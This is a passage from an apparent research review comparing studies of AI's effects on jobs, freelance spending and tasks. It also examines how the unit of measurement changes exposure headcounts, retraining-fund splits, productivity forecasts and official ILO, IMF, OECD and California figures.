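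This matches the American payroll data on who loses and how, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Bonin and colleagues subtracted each firm's own growth trend up to 2023 before comparing adopters with non-adopters. This makes the two groups look similar before 2023 almost automatically, so the flat lines in their charts for those years are weak evidence that the groups were comparable. It also assumes that each firm would have kept growing at its old rate, but a firm that had expanded quickly might have slowed down even without AI. Employment grew at both kinds of firm, so the 8% measures slower growth. The estimate rose to about 14% when they reweighted the non-adopters to resemble the adopters more closely.

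Bonin and colleagues also looked for a loss across the whole economy and found none. They suggest that people the adopters did not hire found work elsewhere, because industries with little AI grew relative to the others. It is unclear from the slides whether the affected jobs were ones AI automates. One slide calls them "AI-substitutable" in its title but highly exposed to augmentation in its text.

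*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) found job growth at the US firms that spent the most on AI per employee. It matched payments that 21,559 firms made through Ramp, a business card and bill payment company, with Revelio Labs' data from online profiles. It counted a firm as an adopter once the firm had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, then ranked adopters by monthly AI spending per employee. Over the first two years after adoption, headcount at the top third was 10.2% higher than at similar firms that had not yet adopted AI, and entry-level headcount was 12% higher. The other two-thirds showed no detectable change.

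Heavy spending on AI may be a sign of growth rather than its cause. A start-up that has just raised money will hire people and buy software in the same few months. Kharazian and colleagues report that adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing, so they compare adopters with firms that adopted later rather than firms that never did. This method accounts for lasting differences between adopters and other firms, but not for firms that buy AI just as they are about to expand. "Entry-level" refers to the seniority of the job, not the age of the person, so the 12% and the 19% shortfall in ADP's data describe slightly different groups of people.

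Managers' accounts suggest small net effects. According to the Atlanta Fed (2026), US executives reported little effect from AI on employment at their firms so far, but expected it to lower headcount by 1.2% over the next three years. In the firm surveys that Eckhardt and Goldschlag cite, about 95% of firms reported no net effect, and the rest split about equally between increases and decreases.

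### Commissions and tasks that moved to AI

Lost work is easiest to see where people sell their work one piece at a time. If a company asks a chatbot to translate a product description instead of posting the job on a freelance marketplace, the number of posts falls. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found large falls in posts for writing, coding and image creation after generative AI arrived. Ole Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for skills such as chatbot development held steady or grew. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that freelancers in exposed occupations lost jobs and earnings.

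These studies follow the marketplaces, so they cannot show whether the clients who stopped posting jobs had started paying for AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses Ramp's payment records, which show how much each firm spends on marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr and on OpenAI and Anthropic. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of the firms' total spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that paid freelancers through a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 no longer did so three years later.

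Stevens then compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT with firms that had used them little. By the third quarter of 2025, the heaviest users had cut the marketplaces' share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than the lightest users, and had raised the AI companies' share by 0.8 points more. The paper reports that the heaviest users spent 3 cents on AI for each dollar they stopped spending on freelancers, though its rounded estimates give about 5 cents (0.8 / 15). The next group of firms spent 30 cents. These figures exclude the time a firm's staff spend prompting the AI and checking its work.

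The study's design exaggerates the decline in freelance spending because the sample includes only firms that paid freelancers in both of the first two quarters of 2022. Firms that later stopped using freelancers stay in the sample, but firms that first hired one in 2023 are left out, so spending would tend to fall even without AI. Firms that happened to have a big freelance project in early 2022 also had the most spending to cut, and Stevens reports that the heaviest users' spending on marketplaces was already falling before ChatGPT. The payment records still show that the firms that cut freelance work most also spent the most on AI.

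For work inside companies, the closest equivalent is to ask people whether AI took over something that a person used to do. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) uses a survey of 1,106 employed adults that the polling company Ipsos ran in July 2026 with a panel recruited by postal address. The survey covered ten common office tasks. Twenty percent said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common was analysing data (7.1%), followed by reading work documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%).

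This is direct evidence that AI has replaced people in some tasks, but it doesn't measure how much work they lost. A respondent who stopped sending a colleague one spreadsheet a month counts the same as one who ended a contract, and three members of a team may all report the same change. The published figure also combines colleagues with contractors, who are more likely to have lost income. In March 2026, an earlier survey by the same organisations asked people about their own jobs. About 20% of full-time workers said AI had taken over parts of their job, and 15% said it had enabled them to do new kinds of work, according to Allwork.Space's *Half of U.S. Adults Used AI Last Week* (2026).

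### The results side by side

| Study | Unit with a score or AI measure | Unit whose outcome is compared | Data and period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Occupation | Age group within occupations | US payrolls, January 2021 to June 2026 | Ages 22–25 in exposed occupations 19% short; no comparable gap for older workers |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Occupation | All workers in an occupation, and new hires aged 22–25 | US household survey, published March 2026 | No clear rise in unemployment; young people's job starts down 14% |
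| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | Occupation, with five scores | All workers in an occupation | US data to early 2025 | Relative rise in unemployment of 0.2–0.3 points with two scores, none with three |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Worker | Worker | Danish survey and registers to December 2024 | Effects on pay and hours above 2% ruled out |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workplace | Workplace | As above | Effects on total hours above 2% ruled out |
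| Bonin and colleagues | Firm | Firm | Danish survey and registers, 2018 to 2025 | Employment about 8% below earlier trend |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Firm | Firm | US payments and online profiles, January 2021 to February 2026 | Headcount up 10.2% at heavy spenders, no detectable change at others |
| Stevens | Firm | Firm's spending on freelancers | US payments, 2021 to 2025 | Spending moved from freelance marketplaces to AI companies |
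| Epoch AI | Task | Task, as reported by a worker | US survey, July 2026 | 20% report a task that moved from a person to AI |

### How the results can coexist

An occupation can lose work without any difference between firms that adopt AI and firms that do not, and the firms can differ even when the occupation as a whole loses nothing. Suppose that 1,000 young support agents work at firms that adopt AI and another 1,000 at firms that do not. If each group falls to 900, a comparison of occupations shows a 10% loss and a comparison of firms shows nothing. If the adopters instead shrink to 920 and the other firms grow to 1,080 by hiring the people the adopters turned away, the firm comparison shows a 16-point gap and the occupation comparison shows nothing. The first case resembles the results of Humlum and Vestergaard, who find that early-career jobs declined with no difference between workplaces.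 The second resembles those of Bonin and colleagues.

AI might reduce hiring even at firms that have not adopted it. These firms may recruit less because they expect to need fewer juniors soon or because they have lost customers to competitors that use AI. Comparing adopters with other firms would miss these effects. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that hiring freezes in anticipation of AI would bias their estimates towards zero. They think effects on non-adopters are small, partly because only 0.5% of the non-users in their survey said that AI had changed their earnings. That is reasonable evidence about pay, but the survey did not cover people who were never hired.

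Epoch AI's survey of employed adults also leaves out people without jobs, which matters most for the kind of loss that the payroll data suggest. Register data record that a workplace hired fewer people, but they can't link a rejected applicant to the AI system that did the work.

Another possibility is that firms automate work with AI that their staff never use. That would help to explain why Humlum and Vestergaard, who rely on employees' reports, find no loss at workplaces that encourage chatbots, while Bonin and colleagues, who rely on the firm's own answer, find one among adopters. It would also fit the American result that young people's jobs declined most where logs show automated use. But the two Danish studies differ in other ways, since Humlum and Vestergaard cover 11 occupations up to 2024, while Bonin and colleagues cover whole firms into 2025. Nobody has yet compared hiring at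 firms that give staff chatbots with hiring at firms that automate work with AI that staff don't use.

The difference in dates explains less than it seems to. The Danish worker data end a year and a half before the latest ADP figures, and AI improved a great deal in between. But the gap in ADP's data was already about 13 points by 2024, measured the same way as in the government survey. If chatbot use had caused a gap of that size in Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard would probably have detected it.

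Much of the disagreement among the firm studies arises because firms adopt AI for different reasons. Three comparisons of adopters with other firms or workplaces produced a fall of 8%, no change and a rise of 10%. A firm may buy AI because it is growing and short of staff, or because it wants to reduce its wage bill. Either group could dominate a sample, and Ramp's customers probably include more of the growing kind. Hampole and colleagues used firms' old recruiting links to get round this problem, but mostly for earlier kinds of AI.

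Finally, something other than AI may have caused part of the occupational gap. The adjustment for education, the decline that began before ChatGPT and the much smaller gap in the government survey all support this. The link with automated use points to AI, as does the timing, since most of the decline came after the pandemic boom had unwound. Geography also gives some support to AI. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the labour force, and it fell least in the states where they use it least. However, states with heavy use may also have more of the firms that over-hired in 2021. AI probably explains some of the 19% shortfall, but no existing study can determine how much.

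### Which unit has the best record for each kind of loss

Occupation scores combined with workers' ages have best tracked the posts that employers leave unfilled. US payroll data, a household survey and Census Bureau records all point in the same direction. Lee Tucker analysed the Census records by age and industry, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite that analysis as support. The evidence that hiring of young people has slowed in exposed occupations is fairly strong for the firms in ADP's sample and moderate for the country. The evidence that AI is the cause is weaker. Adding the share of automated use from the logs makes the scores more informative, but there is no comparable reason in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues to add overall use.

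No measure has a record of predicting layoffs caused by AI, mainly because researchers have found few such layoffs. Studies that match occupation scores to unemployment data would detect a large wave of them and have not found one, but they could miss a small wave. Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence in California's unemployment insurance claims of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with degrees.

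The individual worker is the right unit for measuring cuts in the pay or hours of people who keep working, because two people in the same occupation may use AI very differently. The Danish registers provide the most precise evidence of any study here and show no loss among chatbot users up to December 2024. This evidence does not cover the period since then.

Freelance commissions are best tracked by type of task or skill. Several studies measuring different outcomes found that demand fell for writing and translation, and payment records link falling freelance spending to rising AI spending. This is the clearest case so far of AI replacing paid work, but the market is small. Even in 2021, firms that used freelance marketplaces spent less than 1% of their money there. Workers' reports are the only broad evidence of tasks moving to AI inside companies. They show that such moves are common,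 but not how many hours or jobs were lost as a result.

Firm-level measures have the most mixed record, although in principle firms are where hiring decisions are made. To improve these measures, researchers would need to know what a firm uses AI for as well as how much it spends on it. The obvious next step would be to combine that information with payroll data, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot do this with ADP's current records because ADP anonymises the firms, so nobody can match them to outside data on AI adoption.

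## How the unit changes estimates used in policy

Before a government can act on exposure scores, someone has to convert them into a number of workers, a budget allocation or an output forecast. Each conversion requires choices about what to count, and those choices can change the result severalfold even when people agree on what AI can do.

### Counting exposed workers

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Luca Mouchel, Pierre Bouquet and Yossi Sheffi tested how much a headcount depends on such choices. They asked seven open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, to rate all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O*NET. The models used the classes from 2023 but judged each task against a current AI agent that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software.

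In the main version, the models also received up to five passages from news and research, six survey measures of working conditions in the occupation, and an instruction to split the task into steps and label it by the part that takes up most of the time. A second version, calibrated to Claude use, weights the seven models so that their combined task scores come as close as possible to Anthropic's observed exposure.

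A task that a general AI system can speed up by itself scores 1. A task that also needs special software or image-reading gets a weight the researcher chooses, 0.5 by default. The table shows how many million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5 for different values of this weight.

| Weight on tasks that need extra tools | 2023 ratings by GPT-4 | New ratings with context | New ratings with context, calibrated to Claude use |
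|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 ratings, the count rises from 5.5 million workers (about 4%) to 74.1 million (about 57%), even though the task ratings and the workforce are the same in every row.

The cut-off causes much of this spread. When the weight rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the average worker's exposure rises only from 0.25 to 0.35, but the headcount more than triples because many occupations cross the cut-off together. Adding up the exposed part of everyone's work instead gives a total equivalent to about 19 million full jobs at a weight of 0 and just over 70 million at a weight of 1. That total varies nearly fourfold, while the headcount varies more than thirteenfold.

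The weight also determines whether AI exposure looks more or less common under the new ratings than in 2023. The calibrated count is higher than the 2023 count at a weight of 0 and far lower at a weight of 1. Six of the seven new models rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had, but the new models put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the classes that need extra tools, compared with 41% for GPT-4.

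Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the weight given to tasks that need extra software, because it expresses how much credit to give software that nobody has built yet. This is right for describing the present, but the question is partly empirical for a forecast, since researchers could check how many of the tasks that needed extra software in 2023 have since got it. A ministry might reasonably choose a weight near 0 when planning next year's budget and closer to 1 when planning school curricula.

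Context and calibration change the count too. With the weight fixed at 0.5, the four combinations give these numbers of workers above the cut-off, in millions:

| | All models weighted equally | Models weighted to match Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Without context | 69.0 | 49.9 |
| With context | 39.0 | 30.1 |

Adding context lowers the count by 20 to 30 million. The researchers added the passages, the working conditions and the instruction together, so it is unclear which of them caused the drop.

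Calibration lowers the count of exposed people from 39.0 to 30.1 million, mostly because of one model's low ratings. About 92% of tasks have an observed exposure of zero, so the fitting procedure favours the model with the lowest ratings. Qwen3 received 51% of the weight, and two other models received none. When the researchers changed how the procedure treats the zeros, the calibrated count fell further, to 26.2 million. The drop from calibration is therefore weak evidence that fewer people are exposed.

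Moving from the 2023 ratings to the calibrated ratings with context shifts exposure toward higher-paid workers. The share of workers in occupations rated above 0.5 falls from 4.7% to 0.5% in the lowest-paid fifth and rises from 34.2% to 38.4% in the highest-paid fifth. The highest-paid fifth goes from about a quarter of all exposed workers to a third. The rating for court reporters falls from 0.96 to 0.21, while the rating for paralegals rises from 0.53 to 0.86 and the rating for market research analysts rises from 0.50 to 0.89.

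Both adjustments contribute to this shift. Without either adjustment, average exposure in the highest-paid fifth is 2.9 times that in the lowest-paid fifth. Adding context raises the ratio to 3.9, and calibrating without context raises it to 4.7. Claude's users mostly do knowledge work, so calibration favours models that give low scores wherever few people use Claude. The news and research passages also cover office work better than physical work. The absolute gap between the two fifths hardly changes, however (0.32 under the 2023 ratings and 0.33 with both adjustments), because exposure falls in both.

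Mouchel and colleagues recommend the uncalibrated version for describing what AI can do. They had no independent human check on the labels, and the models they used as judges are much smaller than the AI systems being judged, which may have made the ratings too cautious. There is no strong reason to treat any of the counts in the two tables as the true one.

### Sharing out a retraining fund

Headcounts affect budgets when a government decides which workers to support. Yin and Ogut, who measured how Claude's users differ from the workforce, illustrate this with a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund. They divide it among occupations in two ways, first by each occupation's share of consumer Claude conversations in February 2026 and then by its share of US employment in May 2024.

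Computer and mathematical occupations would get about $3.2 billion under the conversation rule and $340 million under the employment rule. Food preparation and serving would get $70 million under the conversation rule and $880 million under the employment rule. Because the employment rule gives every worker the same amount, a group's platform ratio (its share of conversations divided by its share of employment) is also what its average worker would get under the conversation rule, as a multiple of that amount. The ratio is 9.5 for computing workers and 0.08 for food workers.

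Yin and Ogut's main result is that the conversation rule sends 39% of the fund, or $3.87 billion, to occupations that a workforce-weighted ranking does not identify as exposed. Their appendix supports a narrower claim, that the rule sends this amount to occupations with above-median pay in which more than 60% of workers have a degree. The employment rule uses no exposure rating, so it cannot identify any occupation as exposed, and it gives lorry drivers as much per head as programmers. It would also send some money to the same well-paid occupations, so 39% is not the difference between the two rules.

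The exercise assumes that conversation shares directly measure the need for training. It leaves out who would benefit from a course and what it would cost. Yin and Ogut call it illustrative, and accept that a programme for the workers AI is most likely to affect might need different weights.

A government would more plausibly combine employment with an exposure score. The wage figures in *Who Counts as Exposed?* make it possible to work out what the lowest-paid and highest-paid fifths of workers would then receive from the same fund:

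| Rule for dividing $10 billion | Lowest-paid fifth ($ billion) | Highest-paid fifth ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount for every worker | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| In proportion to the occupation's 2023 score | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| In proportion to its calibrated score with context | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Same amount for every worker in an occupation above 0.5, 2023 score | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Same amount for every worker in an occupation above 0.5, calibrated score with context | 0.04 | 3.3 |

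For the lowest-paid workers, the cut-off matters more than the choice of ratings. With the 2023 scores, replacing proportional payments with a cut-off reduces the money they receive by two-thirds. Many of them work in occupations with some exposed tasks, but few are in occupations where exposed tasks make up more than half the work.

Using an older score could reverse the pattern. In the ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), the correlation with wages is −0.56 for Frey and Osborne's scores and 0.54 for an early version of Felten's. A fund based on the first would favour low-paid occupations, while one based on the second would favour high-paid ones. Yin warns in IZA World of Labor that the choice of AI model to rate the tasks can also affect where training money goes.

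Another weakness of all these rules is that they allocate money based on people who already have jobs. The clearest losses so far are among 22- to 25-year-olds whom employers in exposed occupations did not hire. Those young people are not in an occupation's employment figures, so they would add nothing to its share of the fund.

### Forecasting productivity

To estimate how much AI adds to an economy's output per hour, a forecaster can add up the time it saves in each task:

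economy-wide gain = s₁a₁g₁ + s₂a₂g₂ + … + sₙaₙgₙ

Here s is the task's share of all work in the economy, a is the adoption rate (the fraction of that work for which people use AI), and g is the fraction of time that AI saves when they do. If a task makes up 3% of all work, people use AI for 40% of it, and AI saves a quarter of the time, the task adds 0.03 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.003, or 0.3%.

A forecaster without adoption data might replace the adoption rate, *a*, with a yes-or-no exposure score. The exposed task then counts as if everyone used AI for it, and the gain becomes 0.03 × 1 × 0.25, or 0.75%. If the score belongs to an occupation instead of a task, the estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose the task belongs to an occupation that makes up 10% of all work and has no other exposed tasks. The occupation's score is then 0.3.

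| Unit and measure of use | Calculation | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Task, with its adoption rate | 0.03 × 0.40 × 0.25 | 0.3% |
| Task, exposed or not | 0.03 × 1 × 0.25 | 0.75% |
| Occupation, exposed if above 0.5 | 0.10 × 0 × 0.25 | 0 |
| Occupation, exposed if above 0.25 | 0.10 × 1 × 0.25 | 2.5% |

The same substitution for the whole US economy gives very large estimates of time saved. With the 2023 ratings, the average worker's exposure is 0.146 if only direct exposure counts and 0.557 if tasks that need extra tools count in full. Because AI by definition at least halves the time an exposed task takes, using it for every exposed task would save at least 7% of working time on the narrow definition and 28% on the broad one, if the task weights are treated as shares of time. In the Real-Time Population Survey, American workers' own estimates of the time they saved came to 2.2% of working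 time in the second quarter of 2026.

Even the 7% is probably too high a forecast for full adoption. People tend to start using AI where it helps them most, so the average saving would be smaller among those who have not yet started. The sum also treats tasks as separate, so it leaves out the effects of chains and bottlenecks between them.

The adoption rate has to be measured for each task, because an occupation's rate can be high even when AI assists little of its work. A task's share of chatbot conversations can't be used as the adoption rate, because it already reflects how much of the work the task makes up, so multiplying it by s would count that twice.

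Exposure can still help where no adoption survey exists. Using Microsoft's usage data, Murugan and colleagues found that a country whose average exposure is 0.10 higher tends to have an AI adoption rate 19 percentage points higher. A forecaster could use that relationship to estimate adoption, which is better than assuming it is 100%. But the share of office and other white-collar jobs accounts for 91% of the variation in the national exposure scores, and richer countries have more of those jobs. The relationship may therefore reflect income and internet access as much as what AI can do.

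### What official bodies take the scores to mean

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the IMF and the OECD all publish AI exposure scores for occupations. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) produced the ILO's current index in *Generative AI and jobs*. According to Murugan and colleagues, 1,640 workers in Poland judged how far AI could automate 2,861 tasks, experts reviewed the answers, and a model extended them to 29,753 tasks. The researchers then averaged the task scores for each occupation. UN News (2025) reported that the index draws on "nearly 30,000 real-world job descriptions", which confuses tasks with jobs.

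Gmyrek and colleagues count 34% of employment in high-income countries as exposed to AI, and 11% in low-income countries. In high-income countries, the index's highest exposure band covers only 9.6% of women's jobs and 3.5% of men's. The researchers say the most likely effect is that jobs will be transformed, because most occupations include tasks that need a person.

The ILO's 2026 brief goes further and says that governments should not use exposure scores to forecast job losses. It describes them as early warnings that an occupation's tasks may change, and advises combining them with data on employment, pay, job moves and actual AI use. One of its examples is the typewriter mechanic, whose work disappeared when offices stopped using typewriters, even though no machine had learned to repair them. A low exposure score would not have meant the job was safe. The brief is less consistent on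 training. Its introduction says that the scores help to set priorities for reskilling, but its key points say that nobody should read them as predictions of reskilling needs.

*Gen-AI* (2024), a staff note by Mauro Cazzaniga and colleagues, is the source of the IMF's best-known figure, that almost 40% of global employment is exposed to AI. IMF staff also score complementarity, which is how likely AI is to support the people in an occupation instead of replacing them. According to IMF slides (2024), 27% of jobs in advanced economies have high exposure and high complementarity, and 33% have high exposure and low complementarity. A minister could therefore use the same data to quote 60% as the share of jobs that AI will affect or 33% as the share more at risk.

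The split has some later support. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), another IMF note, links the spread of AI skills to lower employment in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity. This association is across occupations, so it does not show which workers lost out.

The OECD's newest score, presented in *The OECD AI exposure measure*, compares AI's current abilities with what each occupation requires in nine areas, rather than starting from task lists. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* lists language, creativity, vision and manipulation among these areas. A smaller gap means higher potential exposure, and AI comes closest to the requirements of administrative and routine information work. According to the OECD paper, which is meant to inform thinking about the next five to ten years, the actual effects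 will depend on adoption, regulation, how firms reorganise work and what societies choose.

In September 2026, a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2026) adopted a draft resolution that cites an older OECD estimate that the occupations at highest risk of automation account for 27% of employment in OECD countries. This figure counts everyone in those occupations. Earlier estimates that scored individual workers in OECD countries put 9% or 14% of jobs at high risk, though with different methods. The draft also says that employment has grown in the occupations most exposed to AI, so the 27% is a poor guide to job losses so far.

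For rich countries, the IMF's figure is 60%, the ILO's is 34% and the OECD's is 27%. The country groups differ slightly, but the bodies differ more in what they count.

The same choice affects comparisons between rich and poor countries. Murugan and colleagues average the ILO's scores over everyone employed, and find that the most exposed of 141 countries, Luxembourg, scores 2.6 times as high as the least exposed, Burundi. Counting exposed jobs instead gives a gap of about three to one between high-income and low-income countries. Counting only highly exposed jobs gives a much larger gap. In an earlier ILO estimate, 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries and 0.4% in low-income countries were highly exposed, a ratio of nearly fourteen to one. About 69% of Burundi's total exposure comes from subsistence farmers, who have low scores but make up most of the workforce. They count toward the average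 but fall below the cut-off for highly exposed jobs.

Legislators have tended to quote the largest numbers. *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, traces the spread of the 2023 ratings to the IMF, the European Parliament and proposals in the US Senate. The most widely quoted figure is that 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed. The same 2023 paper found that 19% have at least half of their tasks exposed.

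*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff, 2025) turned ratings of tasks into a forecast of lost jobs. Staff working for Senator Bernie Sanders asked ChatGPT to go through the federal government's job descriptions and predict which tasks AI and automation could perform. They reported that the technology could replace nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years. That is more than the 74 million workers in the broadest count from the 2023 ratings, partly because the staff included other kinds of automation. But estimating lost jobs from a list of tasks that machines could do requires assumptions about cost, demand and how employers divide up the remaining work. The figure also depends on one chatbot's ratings, and ratings from different models differ widely.

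California uses exposure scores to look for job losses that have already happened. The state's tracker, updated monthly on the California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market* page, sorts unemployment insurance claims by the exposure of each claimant's most recent occupation. The department describes the results as early signs of possible job loss from AI. The accompanying report, California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026), presents the tracker as a way to inform support for displaced workers.

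UCLA's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, researchers had found no statewide surge in layoffs from highly exposed jobs. Equitable Growth reports that unemployment claims rose among exposed workers who were highly educated, or who worked in San Francisco or in the technology sector. It adds that the tracker's creators warn that other economic changes could explain the increase.

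This is a sounder use of the scores than a forecast because it counts claims that people have actually filed. However, the share of claims from exposed occupations is easy to misread. Suppose that 20,000 of 100,000 claims come from exposed occupations, and that the other 80,000 then fall to 60,000 because construction recovers. The exposed share rises from 20% to 25% even though the number of claims from exposed occupations hasn't changed. A rising share means little unless that number rises too.

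### Which unit fits which decision

The task is the right unit for a productivity forecast, which needs a measured adoption rate and time saving for each task. Surveys of which tasks workers do with AI come closest to supplying the adoption rates. Exposure scores can identify tasks where adoption might grow and help set an upper limit, but they should not be used in place of adoption rates.

Retraining policy needs exposure estimates for both occupations and individual workers. To plan which courses to offer and where, a government needs to estimate how many people might need them, and an occupation's score multiplied by its employment is a reasonable start. Proportional scores are better than a cut-off here, because a small change in the ratings then moves only a small amount of money. To decide who gets a place, an adviser can ask applicants about the tasks they do, much as the skills surveys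 ask, instead of relying on their job titles. A programme limited to current or recent employees would exclude applicants who trained for an exposed occupation but never found work in it, and they need access too.

For early warning of job loss, the evidence so far favours tracking age groups within occupations, and tracking hiring rather than layoffs. A tracker that relies on benefit claims will detect dismissals but miss the graduates whom employers never hired. To see those losses, a state would have to follow how many young people start work in each occupation. Early warning needs only a ranking of occupations, so the problems that make headcounts unreliable affect it less. At the default weight, the calibrated index's ranking correlates at 0.92 with that of the 2023 index, even though their headcounts differ by 6 million. The correlation falls to 0.54 when only direct exposure counts.

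Tracking firms' use of AI requires data from firms, because occupation scores don't identify which employers have adopted it. The adoption rate then depends on whether the agency counts firms or their employees. In a hypothetical town where a hospital with 910 staff uses AI and nine shops with ten staff each do not, 10% of employers have adopted AI, but 91% of employees work for one that has. The 10% is relevant to a scheme that helps small businesses adopt AI, and the 91% to a labour inspectorate deciding how many workers it should inform about their rights. Neither figure measures how much of the work AI does, so the agency would also have to ask each firm which tasks it uses AI for, and whether employees use the AI themselves or it runs without them.
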